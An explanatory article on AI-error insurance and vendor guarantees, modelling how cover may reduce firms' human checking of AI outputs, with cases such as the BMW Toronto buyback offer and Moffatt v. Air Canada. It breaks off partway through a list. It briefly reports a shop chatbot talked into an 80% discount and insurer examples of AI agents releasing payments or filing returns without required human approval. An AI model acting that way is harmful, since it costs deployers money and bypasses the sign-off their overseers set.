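# Insurance and guarantees against AI errors, and the human checking that businesses may drop

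## What businesses can buy against AI errors, and what counts as human oversight

Businesses can buy insurance against errors made by the AI systems they use, and some AI vendors promise to compensate customers when their systems perform badly. Munich Re, a German reinsurer (a company that insures other insurers), has offered such protection since 2018. Specialist insurers followed in 2025 and 2026, as firms began to let AI systems answer customers and send payments on their own. A firm that no longer bears the full cost of an error has less reason to pay people to look for errors. How much this matters for AI depends on what protection the firm has bought and what its people were checking.

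### What an error costs, and who catches it

When a customer of BMW Toronto, a car dealership, asked about selling back his 2021 BMW X3, the dealership's text-message chatbot, Quinn, offered him C$27,162.79, the exact sum he still owed on the car, and booked an appointment to complete the deal. An employee later spotted the problem and called to withdraw the offer, and the dealership reinstated it only after the broadcaster CBC News got in touch, according to Canadian Auto Dealer's *It's okay to stub your toe* (2026). The sales manager told CBC that a miscommunication by a human employee had led the chatbot to mistake the loan balance for the purchase price, The Drive reported. Carscoops' *A BMW Dealership Let An AI Make Offers, It Cost Them $7,000* reports that the dealership is changing its procedures so that only human employees present buyback offers.

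The dealership did have somebody checking, but only after the customer had his offer. A smaller retailer may have nobody checking when its chatbot makes an offer. In February 2026 the anonymous owner of a small British online shop wrote on Reddit that a customer had spent an hour persuading his chatbot to give a discount of 25% and then 80%, and had placed an order worth more than £8,000. According to the post, quoted in dev.ua's *A shopper in Britain convinced an AI assistant*, the bot's job was to answer questions from 6 pm to 9 am, when the owner was away. Sing Tao Headline's *AI客服傳「自作主張」生成兩折優惠 英國小店取消訂單 恐陷入法律糾紛* (2026) reported that the shop required a person to approve every discount. The owner cancelled the order and refunded the customer. Nobody seems to have verified the story independently, so it is better as an illustration than as evidence.

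Sometimes a court or tribunal decides who pays for an AI error. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims ruling by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline's chatbot had told a passenger that he could apply for a reduced bereavement fare after buying his ticket. The airline's web page ruled out such requests once travel was complete. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this, found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees, for a total of C$812.02.

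These sums are small, but according to Munich Re's *aiSure*, AI goes on making the same mistake until someone identifies and corrects it. A hundred passengers with the same claim would have cost Air Canada about C$65,000 in damages alone.

### Human oversight and moral hazard

BMW Toronto, the British shop and Air Canada are all *deployers*, which are businesses that use an AI system in their own work or offer it to their customers, whether or not they built it. The *vendor* is the company that sells or licenses them the system.

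*Human oversight* covers three activities, and firms can cut one while keeping the others. People can review the AI's outputs, as the Toronto employee who caught the offer did, and as staff there will now do before any offer goes out. They can test the system before use by asking it questions whose answers they already know. A trial quote for a car with an unpaid loan might have exposed Quinn's error before a customer did. They can also monitor the system during use by reading its logs, following complaints and watching for a fall in accuracy. The only monitoring described in the Air Canada ruling is a customer writing in. The passenger used the chatbot on 11 November 2022, and an airline representative admitted to "misleading words" and noted the issue for correction on 8 February 2023, almost three months later.

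The cost of human review grows with every output a person looks at, so review is the obvious target when a firm wants savings from automation. Testing costs most before launch, and monitoring costs something for as long as the system runs. Each of the three also misses some errors. Inside Retail's *Why retailers can’t escape responsibility for AI chatbots* reports that the Australian supermarket chain Woolworths adjusted its shopping assistant Olive after customers shared screenshots of it rambling about its "mother", and that later tests found it also struggled with basic product prices. Reading a few odd conversations would not have shown how often the prices were wrong.

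*Moral hazard* is the tendency to take less care to avoid a loss when someone else will pay for it. The term comes from insurance and doesn't imply dishonesty. For example, a dealership has less reason to pay someone to check its buyback offers if an insurer will cover the losses from bad ones. Hinojosa argues in *The Bot Gave Away the Store* that the law should hold businesses to their chatbots' promises because this gives them a reason to maintain meaningful oversight. Insurance weakens that reason because the insurer covers part of the loss.

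Businesses also reduce human oversight for reasons other than insurance. Phil Dawson, head of AI policy at the specialist insurer Armilla, told the news agency AFP, in a report that Newsmax carried, that the whole intent of advanced AI is "to substantially replace human assistance and oversight in decisions". Firms that buy AI to save labour will cut some review whether or not they are insured, so when an insured firm drops a check, it is hard to tell how much the insurance contributed.

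### Three kinds of protection

Under a **performance guarantee**, the vendor promises to pay the deployer if the AI misses an agreed standard, such as an accuracy rate. The guarantee helps sell the system but leaves a liability on the vendor's balance sheet, and an insurer can take over that liability. Munich Re offers this cover to vendors under the name aiSure. One of its clients, Barker, uses AI to price luxury goods that serve as collateral for loans. Barker pays the difference if a valuation is wrong, and Munich Re covers those payments.

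In February 2026 Mosaic, a specialist insurer, joined Munich Re in offering vendors a policy of this type, with initial cover of up to 15 million euros, US dollars or Canadian dollars (Mixides, 2026, *Mosaic and Munich Re introduce AI-specific insurance for developers*). Mosaic underwrites and sells the policy, Munich Re contributes its analysis of AI risk, and claims are settled using measured performance data. Older cyber and technology policies still cover outages, data breaches and negligent deployment, which may include cases where a deployer skipped its own checks. Munich Re also offers a policy for errors by AI models with limits of up to $50 million, a spokesman told the Wall Street Journal, whose report appeared in Hindustan Times as *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.

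**AI liability cover** is insurance that pays legal costs and damages when someone sues the deployer over an AI error. Armilla (2025) launched such a policy on 30 April 2025 with Chaucer, an insurer that works through the Lloyd's of London market. It applies when an AI system causes damages by failing to perform as intended, making critical errors or hallucinating (presenting false content as fact). Armilla justified the product partly by citing a count by George Washington University researchers of more than 150 US lawsuits over AI incidents in five years. It tests models for weaknesses before agreeing to cover them, as Newsmax reported, and avoids medical diagnostics and mental health. A deployer that buys this cover may therefore get a test it would not have run itself.

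**Own-loss cover** pays for the deployer's own financial losses from AI errors, without anyone having to sue. Munich Re first insured vendors, then extended its cover to firms that run AI for their own purposes, which it can pay for lost revenue and interrupted business. Munich Re's *Insure the performance of your Artificial Intelligence solutions* gives the example of a regional bank that has always used property valuers before granting mortgages and now wants its own AI models to take over the task. Munich Re reviews and insures the model, then bears the bank's losses from any error that a human valuer would have avoided.

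The example is an advertisement that names no bank. It describes a bank replacing human judgement with an insured model, and doesn't mention anyone at the bank who continues to check valuations. If the model values houses as well as the valuers did, the bank saves money without losing accuracy. If the model is worse, insurance may cover the bank's losses, but not those of borrowers who took on too much debt against an overvalued house.

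Whether a deployer is paid can depend on which kind of protection it holds. BMW Toronto honoured its offer after journalists called, without a court order, so liability cover might well have paid nothing. Own-loss cover might have paid if the policy included this type of loss and the deductible (the dealership's own share of each loss) was below C$7,000. Payment under a vendor's guarantee would have depended on the agreed standard, and a single bad offer would probably not have breached a promise about average accuracy.

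### New policies for small firms

The earliest of these products suited vendors and large companies. In March 2026 HSB, a specialty insurer owned by Munich Re, introduced AI liability cover for small and medium-sized businesses. Partner insurers were to add it to their ordinary business policies once regulators approved. In one of HSB's examples, an appliance retailer's employee uses a chatbot to write instructions for installing a dishwasher, and the instructions cause a leak that extensively damages the customer's home.

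In November 2026, Cowbell, a US insurer of small and mid-sized firms, announced a broader policy for businesses whose AI agents (systems that take actions as well as produce text) handle customer service, payments and other core work. The policy goes on sale on 1 January 2027 and covers both a business's own losses and its liability to others (Insurance Journal, *Cowbell to Offer Standalone AI Liability Insurance for US SMEs*, 2026). Its trigger, the event or measurement that makes a policy or guarantee pay, is an "AI Incident", which is defined to include an AI tool acting without required approval.

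*Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) reports Cowbell's examples of losses the policy is meant to cover. In one, an accounts-payable agent misreads approval statuses and releases duplicate payments with no human sign-off, and the money becomes hard to recover when a supplier goes into liquidation. In another, a bookkeeping agent files clients' tax returns at outdated rates with no human review, and the clients sue the bookkeeper over the penalties. Cowbell considers oversight when deciding which firms to insure and at what price. Its underwriters assess how a firm monitors its AI tools, what authority the tools have and what controls govern them.

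In Mexico, a company named Harbor already sells insurance for AI agents. In Expansión's *Ya existen pólizas de seguro para las alucinaciones de la IA* (24 November 2026), Juan Vecino, Harbor's head of strategy, puts the annual premium at 1% to 5% of the sum insured, with a minimum of around 190,000 pesos. A firm that wants 20 million pesos of cover would therefore pay between 200,000 and one million pesos a year. Good controls can lower the premium by up to 25%, while risks that the insurer detects or a lack of human supervision can raise it by up to 50%. Harbor will insure a fully autonomous agent if the firm declares the autonomy and the insurer takes it into account in the price.

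This lets a deployer compare the discount for controls with the wages of the people who would do the reviewing. On a premium of one million pesos, the largest discount is worth 250,000 pesos a year. A San Francisco startup also called Harbor, apparently the same company, raised $10 million in October 2026, according to Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026). It plans to monitor every AI agent that a client runs, block bad actions before they happen and insure the remaining risk. The insurer's software would then do some of the monitoring that the deployer's staff might have done.

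### A young market

The broker Aon estimates that over 90% of insured AI risk sits in ordinary policies that neither mention AI nor exclude it, according to Hindustan Times. Such "silent" cover probably does little to make firms careless, because a firm is unlikely to relax its checks because of insurance it does not know it has. Insurers are also starting to exclude AI losses from general policies. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office, which writes standard policy forms for US insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI, as Fenwick notes. By mid-2026 insurers had filed 2,369 such exclusions across 49 states, according to Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. Few policies carry these exclusions so far, but the prospect of them pushes firms towards specialist products, whose buyers know what AI cover they have.

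Forecasts for those products are large, but there have been few claims. The Deloitte Center for Financial Services projects global AI premiums of up to $4.8 billion by 2032. The Geneva Association, the insurance industry's research body, surveyed 600 business insurance buyers in six countries. More than 90% saw a need for AI cover, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it, though saying so does not commit them to buying. Allianz Commercial reported in November 2026 that it was tracking AI-related claims worth millions of euros, but IT-Online's *Reported AI losses understate true risk* (2026) lists among the examples vehicle accidents blamed on defective AI safety systems and shareholder suits over misleading statements about AI, which are unlike a chatbot's wrong quote. Allianz added that, on current claims, AI would not rank among the top 20 causes of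 loss for commercial insurers, though it thinks many AI losses go unrecognised because they are recorded under other headings. Insurers therefore have little claims history from which to judge how much a deployer's human oversight is worth.

### Two meanings of "warranty"

Munich Re and many vendors use "performance warranty" to mean a vendor's promise to pay if its AI system fails. Insurance law has long used "warranty" for a promise that the insured makes to the insurer, such as locking the premises at night, and an insured that breaks it can lose its cover. Applied to AI, the word could therefore mean either the vendor's promise to pay or a deployer's promise to have people check the system. These promises have nearly opposite effects on oversight, and a reader of a contract who confuses them will misjudge what each party owes.

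The vendor's promise is better called a performance guarantee. The deployer's promise to its insurer is a policy condition, which is something the insured must do to keep its cover, such as having people approve payments above a certain size. A policy condition differs from an exclusion, which names losses the policy does not pay for however careful the insured has been.

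## Why cover makes checking less worthwhile

Economists developed a simple model of how insurance affects the care people take against risks such as fires, thefts and car accidents. It applies almost unchanged to a deployer that checks its AI while somebody else pays for part of each error.

### The basic model

Suppose a firm does an amount of checking e, measured for instance in reviewer hours, at a cost c(e). An error gets past the firm and causes a loss L with probability p(e). More checking lowers p(e), though each extra hour finds fewer errors than the hour before. The firm has bought cover that pays a share a of the loss, for a fixed premium P. Its expected cost is

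c(e) + p(e)(1-a)L + P.

To keep this as low as possible, the firm adds hours until the next one costs as much as it saves:

-p'(e)(1-a)L = c'(e).

Here -p'(e) is how much one more hour lowers the probability of a loss, and c'(e) is the cost of that hour. The premium drops out because the firm pays it however little it checks. If the firm counted the whole loss, including the part that the insurer pays, it would go on checking until

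-p'(e)L = c'(e).

The conditions differ only by the factor 1-a. Without cover (a = 0) they are the same. With full cover (a = 1) the left side of the firm's condition is zero, and the firm has no financial reason to check at all. In between, checking falls steadily as cover rises. Differentiating the firm's condition gives

de/da = p'(e)L / [p''(e)(1-a)L + c''(e)],

which is negative, because p'(e) is negative and both terms in the brackets are positive when extra hours find less and cost more. A deductible is one way to set a.

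The problem arises because the policy can't fully describe the care the firm should take. According to *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* (Parra and Winter, 2023), moral hazard would not be an issue if a contract specified the insured's care in every respect. Car insurance does not specify how attentive a driver must be. Similarly, a policy for an AI system can require an employee to approve each refund, but it can hardly specify how closely she reads the request.

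Parra and Winter also show that a risk-averse buyer should always have some cover but never full cover. The first dollar of cover relieves the buyer of some risk, and the resulting drop in care does almost no harm because the buyer still bears nearly the whole loss. The last dollar removes hardly any risk, and by then the buyer has almost no reason left to be careful. A deployer with thousands of small AI errors a year can predict the total loss fairly well, so cover for them does little except weaken checking. Cover makes more sense for a rare error that could bankrupt the firm.

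### A worked example

A firm's AI answers customers' questions, and 2% of the answers are wrong. Each wrong answer costs $50. A human reviewer catches 80% of the errors and costs $0.50 per answer. Without review, the expected loss is 2% of $50, or $1.00 per answer. Review prevents $0.80 of that loss for $0.50, so an uninsured firm reviews every answer.

Now suppose the firm buys cover that pays 60% of each loss, for a fixed premium. A review still prevents $0.80 of losses, but the insurer would have paid $0.48 of that, so the firm saves only $0.32 and stops reviewing.

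If the firm handles 100,000 answers a year, it saves $50,000 in reviewers' pay and bears an extra $32,000 in losses, so it is $18,000 better off. The insurer pays out an extra $48,000, which leaves the two together $30,000 worse off.

The firm stops reviewing when its share of the $0.80 falls below $0.50, which happens once cover exceeds 37.5%. In general the break-even share is

a* = 1 - k/(qrL),

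where k is the cost of a review, q the error rate and r the share of errors that the reviewer catches. A costly review that only just pays for itself will therefore disappear with very little cover, while a cheap check on expensive mistakes can survive 90% cover. For example, if the same reviewer checked payments where an error costs $1,000, a review would save $16 and the firm would go on reviewing until cover reached about 97%.

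The error rate matters as much as the cover:

| AI's error rate | Loss prevented per $0.50 review | Firm's share with 60% cover | Uninsured firm | Insured firm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $0.40 | $0.16 | Stops | Stops |
| 2% | $0.80 | $0.32 | Reviews | Stops |
| 4% | $1.60 | $0.64 | Reviews | Reviews |

### Wasteful and sensible cuts

Cutting human review is sensible if the review costs more than the whole loss it prevents, including any part the insurer pays, and wasteful if it costs less. In the example, review is worthwhile above an error rate of 1.25%, but the insured firm reviews only above 3.125%, so insurance causes waste between these rates. At a 1% error rate, the firm should stop reviewing even without cover, while at 2% only the cover makes stopping attractive.

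So a firm that buys cover and then drops a check has not necessarily done anything wrong. If its AI's error rate has fallen from 2% to 1%, it would have been right to drop the check even without cover. To tell whether a dropped check was still worth doing, someone has to know the error rate, and review is one way a firm learns it.

Measuring the error rate costs much less than reviewing everything. A firm can use a labelled sample, a set of AI outputs that someone has checked and marked right or wrong. In a sample of 500 answers, an AI with a 1% error rate would make about 5 errors and one with a 2% rate about 10, but either could easily make 7 by chance. In a sample of 2,000, the expected numbers are 20 and 40, which are much harder to confuse. At $0.50 an answer, the larger sample costs $1,000, while the firm and its insurer would lose $30,000 a year if the firm wrongly stopped reviewing.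 If an insured firm stops sampling as well as reviewing, it can no longer tell whether dropping the review was sensible.

The result also depends on what share of errors the reviewer catches. At a 2% error rate, a reviewer who catches only half the errors saves $0.50 per answer, which is exactly what the review costs. If the reviewer catches fewer, the firm should drop the review or improve it. Automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without checking it properly, could easily reduce the catch rate this far.

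The loss in this calculation must include what other people lose. Suppose each error costs a customer a further $20 that he never claims back. At a 1% error rate, a review then prevents $0.56 of total losses, more than its $0.50 cost. The firm counts only its own $0.40, so it stops reviewing even if it has no insurance. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from a model in which deployers choose how much to verify AI outputs. They verify too little whenever they bear less than the full liability. The paper adds that one firm's checking also benefits others by creating precedents, tools and shared knowledge about safety, which nobody pays the firm for.

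Reviewers may also lose the skill of catching errors once they stop looking for them. Bauer (2026), in *Insuring the Fallback*, treats this skill as something firms build by keeping people engaged and lose gradually when they don't. A firm that sensibly stops reviewing when the error rate is 1% may find, after a software update pushes the rate back up to 2%, that its staff catch fewer than the 80% of errors they used to catch. The saving from dropping review should therefore cover the cost of rebuilding the skill.

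### What still pushes an insured firm to check

Cover rarely pays for everything an error costs. The firm in the example bears $20 of each $50 loss and would need to bear $31.25 for review to be worthwhile. If each error also cost it $11.25 in staff time, penalties or lost profit that no policy covers, it would go back to reviewing.

Lost customers are probably the largest of these costs for many firms. *Agentic AI and Hallucinations* (2025) models competing sellers of AI services who repeatedly choose which AI model to use, how much effort to spend verifying its output and what price to charge. Verification costs money and customers can't write it into a contract, but a seller will still verify if skimping would put enough future profit at risk. This works well for a bookkeeper whose clients return every year and find out when their tax returns were wrong, but badly for a shop whose customers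 buy once or never notice that its AI overcharged them.

A premium can also restore the incentive, if it responds to checking. Let the premium depend on effort, P(e). The firm's condition becomes

-p'(e)(1-a)L - P'(e) = c'(e).

If the insurer charges exactly what it expects to pay out, the premium is P(e) = a·p(e)L. Each extra hour of checking then lowers the premium by the amount it saves the insurer. The firm's condition is again -p'(e)L = c'(e), so it checks as much as it would without insurance.

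In the example, the insurer expects to pay $0.60 on an unreviewed answer and $0.12 on a reviewed one, so it could offer a discount of up to $0.48 for review. A review costs the firm $0.50 and saves it $0.32, so a discount of $0.18 would cover the difference. Harbor's largest discount for good controls in Mexico, 25%, would take $0.15 off a $0.60 premium, just short of that amount. Its surcharge of up to 50% for a lack of human supervision would add as much as $0.30, which is more than enough.

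A fixed premium removes this incentive, and the firm itself may end up worse off. If it keeps reviewing and the insurer prices the cover accordingly, each answer costs it $0.70, made up of $0.50 for the review, $0.08 in retained losses and $0.12 in premium. Once the premium is fixed at $0.12, the firm can drop the review and cut its cost to $0.52. An insurer that can't see whether anybody reviews will expect this and charge $0.60. The firm then pays $1.00 in total, because it also bears $0.40 in retained losses. It would rather commit to reviewing, but it has no way to make that promise believable.

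The effect of cover on checking therefore depends on what the insurer can see. Shavell (1979), in *On Moral Hazard and Insurance*, analysed separately the cases where the insurer can and cannot observe the insured's care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which studies insurance for the most advanced AI systems, attributes distorted incentives to insurers' inability to perfectly observe the insured's efforts or the true probability of an accident.

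Insurers may learn something from a firm's claims even if they never see its checking. A firm with few claims looks like a better risk and can get a lower premium at renewal. Parra and Winter find that this prospect improves care when insurers are also unsure how risky each customer is to begin with. In their model, if insurers know that initial risk and only the care is hidden, repeating the contract each year brings no benefit. This approach is hard to apply to AI errors because claims are still few and a year without one is weak evidence of how well a firm checks.

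An insurer could also audit how well a firm's staff catch AI errors. Bauer models professional firms, such as radiology practices, that promise to compensate clients for AI errors their staff miss, and pass part of this liability to an insurer. An audit sometimes reveals the staff's skill, and the insurer then bases the premium on it. Otherwise the insurer charges a standard rate. If it sets that rate for the profession as a whole (class rating), competent firms subsidise careless ones and gain less from keeping their staff's skills up. More reliable audits reduce the subsidy. In the example, ignoring the insurer's mark-up, Bauer's formula implies that the firm would resume reviewing only if audits revealed its staff's skill at least 37.5% of the time. The paper is a theoretical preprint by a single author at a consultancy, and it is not evidence of how insurers behave.

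### A premium schedule that buys review

Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki (2021), in *Algorithmic Insurance*, work out how much human oversight a premium schedule would induce in one case, AI that reads mammograms. Their policyholder is the AI's provider, whereas the firm in the basic model is a deployer. The insurer charges for the claims it expects to pay, plus an amount for the capital it must hold against very bad years. The premium falls as people catch more of the AI's errors. The provider chooses a level of oversight, written ζ and running from 0 to 1, so that

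c'(ζ) = A·ξ·g'(ζ).

The left side is the cost of a little more oversight. The right side is the premium it saves, where A is the premium without oversight, ξ is the largest share of the risk that oversight can remove, and g(ζ) is how much of that reduction the provider achieves at oversight level ζ. This is the basic model's condition with the premium saving as the only benefit.

In the mammography case, ζ is the share of examinations that a radiologist also reads. Having a radiologist read all 50,000 screening examinations in a year would cost about $1.75 million, at $34.93 each. Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki assume that full review would halve the risk, and that partial review costs much less per error caught because radiologists can concentrate on cases where the AI's prediction is uncertain. The premium saving alone then justifies reading 33% of screening mammograms and 46% of diagnostic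 ones, which are for women with symptoms or a suspicious earlier result. On their figures, reading a third of the screening mammograms costs roughly $64,000 and cuts the premium of about $1.3 million by about $128,000.

Full review becomes worthwhile when the calculation also includes the provider's own retained losses and the capital it must hold. An insurer's discount reflects only what the insurer saves, and most of the expected loss here is the cost of following up false alarms, which the policy doesn't cover. A firm that considered only the discount would leave two-thirds of the screening images unread.

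The percentages depend on assumed curves for the cost and benefit of review, and on treating the provider and the hospital as a single decision-maker. The hospital might employ the radiologists while the provider receives the discount, and the provider would then have to pass some of it on to the hospital. Still, targeting the uncertain cases carries over to other uses of AI. Suppose that in the chatbot example a quarter of the answers contain three-quarters of the errors. The error rate in this quarter is 6%, so reviewing one of these answers saves $2.40 on average. Even with 60% cover, the firm keeps $0.96 of that and goes on reviewing. The error rate in the remaining answers is about 0.7%, so reviewing them isn't worthwhile whether or not the firm is insured.

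Bertsimas and Orfanoudaki also propose that the insurer set the AI's decision threshold, the score above which it flags an image as suspicious. The insurer could verify the threshold through logs and audits, and refuse claims for decisions made at any other threshold. Human review is harder to verify, because a log can show that a radiologist opened an image but can hardly show whether she looked at it carefully.

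### When the vendor's care matters too

Under a performance guarantee, the vendor that built the AI also pays for its errors. The buyer can check less and the vendor can build a worse product, and neither can easily see what the other is doing. Cooper and Ross's *Product Warranties and Double Moral Hazard* (1985) analysed this problem for ordinary goods. In its model, described in detail in Coricelli and Luini's *Double Moral Hazard*, the seller chooses a product's quality and the buyer chooses how carefully to maintain it, and both choices affect the chance that it fails.

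Let g be the share of the loss that the vendor pays under the guarantee, q the quality of the AI and k(q) the cost of providing it. The probability of a loss now depends on both parties, p(e, q). The buyer checks until

-(∂p/∂e)(1-g)L = c'(e),

and the vendor improves the AI until

-(∂p/∂q)gL = k'(q).

If the vendor covers a share g of the loss from an AI error, it takes account of that share and the buyer takes account of the remaining 1-g. With full protection (g = 1), the vendor has every reason to improve the AI, but the buyer has no reason to check it. With no protection (g = 0), the buyer checks as much as it should, but the vendor has no reason other than its reputation to improve the AI. No value of g makes both count the whole loss. Cooper and Ross use this to explain why sellers normally offer only partial protection.

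How much harm this does depends on how quality and care interact. If they are complements, so that care is more useful with a better product, a partial guarantee leaves both lower than they should be. If they are substitutes, the result is ambiguous, as Coricelli and Luini note. Quality and the review of AI outputs look like substitutes, because a reviewer finds less to correct when the AI makes fewer errors. In the worked example, a review was worth $0.80 at a 2% error rate and $0.40 at 1%. Other work by the deployer may complement quality. For instance, keeping product information up to date is probably more useful with an AI that uses it accurately.

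Suppose the vendor can pay to cut the error rate from 2% to 1%. Under a full guarantee, the buyer doesn't review answers, and the vendor makes the improvement if it costs less than the $0.50 per answer that it saves in payouts. The total cost per answer is then $0.50 in errors plus the cost of the improvement. With no guarantee, the buyer reviews the answers of a 2% system, and errors and reviews together cost $0.70. If the improvement costs $0.10, the full guarantee is cheaper, at $0.60, and dropping review is sensible. If it costs $0.40, the full guarantee still results in a better AI, but the total is $0.90, compared with $0.70 with review and no guarantee.

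Cooper and Ross (1988), in *An Intertemporal Model of Warranties*, find that a guarantee whose coverage falls over time can balance the seller's incentive to provide quality with the buyer's incentive to take care, and under certain conditions achieve the ideal result. With a washing machine, for example, the seller chooses quality once, at the factory, so generous early cover is enough to motivate it, while the buyer has to be careful for years. Coricelli and Luini doubt that the result is robust, since it depends on this difference in timing and on quality and care acting separately. It would be weaker still for AI that the vendor keeps updating after the sale, because a guarantee that had expired by the time of an update would give the vendor no reason to make sure the update worked.

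### When users overrate the AI

Obidzinski and Oytana (2025), in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*, ask how the law should divide liability between an AI's vendor and its user when errors harm somebody else. In one example, a doctor uses AI to read a scan. The AI predicts whether the patient is ill, and the doctor tries to work out whether a risky treatment would help if the patient is ill. The doctor gives the treatment if the AI's prediction supports it, unless the doctor has found that it would be useless.

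Writing 1-a for the user's share of liability, her condition is

(1-a)(1-q̃)(1-v)D = c'(e).

Here q̃ is the accuracy she believes the AI has, 1-v is the probability that the treatment would not help even if the patient were ill, and D is the harm from treating a healthy patient. As in the basic model, the factor 1-a reduces her effort, and a higher q̃ reduces it in the same way. A user who thinks a 98% accurate AI is 99% accurate sees half as much benefit in checking, just as she would with 50% cover. In the chatbot example, a firm that made this mistake would stop reviewing even without insurance.

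Obidzinski and Oytana find that users should bear all the liability if they judge the AI correctly. Users then choose the right amount of effort, and because they know how accurate the AI is, they will pay more for a more accurate one. The vendor therefore profits from investing in accuracy without being liable for anything. Cooper and Ross reach a different result because buyers in their model can't observe quality, so the vendor needs some other reason to provide it, such as having to pay for failures.

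If users overrate the AI, they check too little even when they are fully liable for its errors. The vendor also invests too much in accuracy if users' confidence rises faster than real accuracy, because customers then pay for more improvement than they get. It invests too little if their confidence rises more slowly.

Making the vendor share the liability directly weakens the user's incentive to check. It can still reduce the total cost of errors, accuracy and effort, but only by changing how accurate the vendor makes the AI. If the vendor would otherwise overinvest in accuracy, bearing some of the losses leads it to choose a lower level, closer to the ideal. Users notice that the AI is less accurate and check more carefully. If this outweighs the direct effect of their smaller liability, they check more overall. If the vendor would otherwise underinvest, sharing liability could raise or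 lower accuracy, and may make matters worse.

In the basic model, moving losses away from the firm always reduces checking, but this holds only while the AI stays the same. If the vendor changes the AI in response, total costs may fall, and users may even check more. The condition for this is demanding, and the model assumes a monopoly vendor, users and vendors who can always pay, and a fixed rule for when to go ahead with the risky option. Nobody appears to have tested it on actual guarantees. Obidzinski and Oytana also consider users who distrust and underrate AI. Full liability makes these users check too much, so some cover might bring them closer to the right amount.

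The argument for sharing liability applies to vendors but not to insurers. An insurer that covers a deployer's losses doesn't choose how accurate the AI is, so its payments lead the deployer to check less without improving the product, unless the insurer can recover the money from the vendor. A vendor that insures its guarantee, as aiSure clients do, has a financial reason to improve a bad AI only if its premium depends on how well the AI performs.

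## Guarantees sold as a replacement for the buyer's own checks

In the basic model, a deployer with cover decides for itself to check less, but in practice the seller sometimes suggests it. Munich Re tells AI vendors that doubtful customers slow sales by insisting on a long proof of concept (POC), a trial in which the buyer runs the system on its own work before deciding whether to buy. The company presents a performance guarantee as the remedy, asking in its *Frequently Asked Questions*, "why perform lengthy POCs when the outcome is insured?"

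A trial shows where the AI goes wrong as well as how often. A firm testing a tool that reads invoices might find that it fails on handwritten ones, and decide to send those to a clerk. A firm that relies on the guarantee instead finds out after it has paid its suppliers the wrong amounts, and it gets compensation only if the errors breach the agreed standard.

Munich Re does some testing of its own before insuring a model. It examines how the vendor built the model, looks for problems such as unrepresentative training data, and uses past performance to estimate how likely the model is to fall short. If twenty customers would otherwise each spend three months measuring the same model's accuracy, one good test is cheaper and probably no worse.

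When a buyer drops a check, it is lost unless somebody else now does it, can act on what they find, and pays if they miss something. Munich Re can take over measuring a tool's general accuracy, but it can't easily find out how well the tool handles one buyer's invoices. A short trial would still show this, and Munich Re argues only against lengthy ones. On the same page, it says that insurance complements a firm's own risk management.

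### Cars, batteries and luxury goods

Munich Re gives the example of a car maker that runs its own AI for final quality control before cars go to dealers. The insurance covers the car maker's own losses and is not a vendor's guarantee. Munich Re pays if the AI's error rate drifts past an agreed threshold and substandard cars leave the factory. Munich Re doesn't mention any human inspectors working alongside the AI. The car maker bears the losses from errors within the threshold, and it still controls the assembly line and decides what to do with cars the AI rejects.

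Munich Re describes this as protection against distributing substandard cars, but it protects the manufacturer only against the cost of doing so. Suppose a factory builds 200,000 cars a year, 1% of them have a fault at final inspection, and the AI misses 5% of the faults. Then 100 faulty cars reach customers. If the AI gets worse and misses 10%, 200 reach customers. The insurer may pay for the extra 100, but the drivers still have faulty cars. To notice the change, somebody has to keep inspecting some of the cars that the AI has passed, and nobody will if the car maker drops its inspectors entirely.

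TWAICE, a German software company, offers a battery guarantee that is easier to defend. It estimates the state of health of electric-vehicle batteries, which manufacturers need to know when deciding whether to replace one. Previously, testing a battery meant removing it and taking it to a plant or laboratory, which Michael Berger of Munich Re described to Carrier Management in 2022 as slow, expensive and not always possible. TWAICE instead runs a continuously updated simulation of each battery, so a customer can see an estimate at any time. If the estimate was off by more than 2%, the customer would receive eight times what it had paid, which the magazine took to mean the price of the battery. Munich Re backed the guarantee.

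The manual test disappears, TWAICE and its insurer pay for the larger errors, and the manufacturer still decides when to replace the battery. Dropping the test looks sensible, because a continuous estimate replaces an occasional test, or provides a check where there was none because nobody could remove the battery. But manufacturers still have a strong reason to test a few batteries by hand. The payout is large, and to claim it a customer has to show that the estimate was wrong, most obviously with a manual test.

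Barker's guaranteed valuations of luxury goods replace a less visible safeguard, the lender's caution about how much to lend. Munich Re explains that inaccurate prices lead lenders to lend less against such goods, though it doesn't name a check that they give up. Suppose Barker values a watch at $20,000 and it is really worth $14,000. A cautious lender that advances $10,000 is still covered by the watch. A lender that trusts the guarantee might advance $16,000 and rely on Barker for the missing $2,000. It also has less reason to pay for a second appraisal.

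Barker sets the price and pays the difference if it is wrong, so the valuation check has moved from the lender to Barker. The lender still chooses its borrowers and decides how much to lend. It may also have to describe the watch's condition to Barker, and a careless description could lead to a wrong valuation that isn't Barker's fault. The contract would determine whether Barker pays in that case.

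### How a chargeback guarantee works

Online shops have replaced human checks with guarantees on a much larger scale. When a thief buys something with a stolen card, the cardholder complains to the bank, which takes the money back from the shop. This *chargeback* leaves the shop with neither the goods nor the payment. Many shops therefore pay people to look for suspicious orders before shipping them. Large merchants can employ hundreds of staff to review orders, returns and refund claims, according to the annual report for 2025 (*Form 20-F*) from Riskified, an Israeli fraud-screening company.

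Riskified and its competitor Signifyd take over from retailers both the decision to accept an order and the loss if that decision is wrong. Bain's *Boost Long-Term E-commerce Growth with Payments Optimization* recommends both companies to retailers as providers of "guaranteed payments". Riskified reviewed orders worth $155.1 billion in 2025, which it estimates was about 2.5% of online retail worldwide. Its revenue reached $115.2 million in the third quarter of 2026, up 41% on a year earlier, according to finanzen.at's *Riskified* (2026).

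The annual report describes the usual terms, under which a guaranteed order goes through five steps:

1. The shop and Riskified agree a fee, which is a percentage of the value of the orders that Riskified approves. The fee depends on the shop's industry, its past fraud and other risks. Riskified also promises to approve a minimum share of orders, measured by value.
2. When a customer checks out, the shop sends the order to Riskified. Its models compare hundreds of details with past transactions and approve or decline the order automatically.
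3. The shop ships the approved order and owes the fee.
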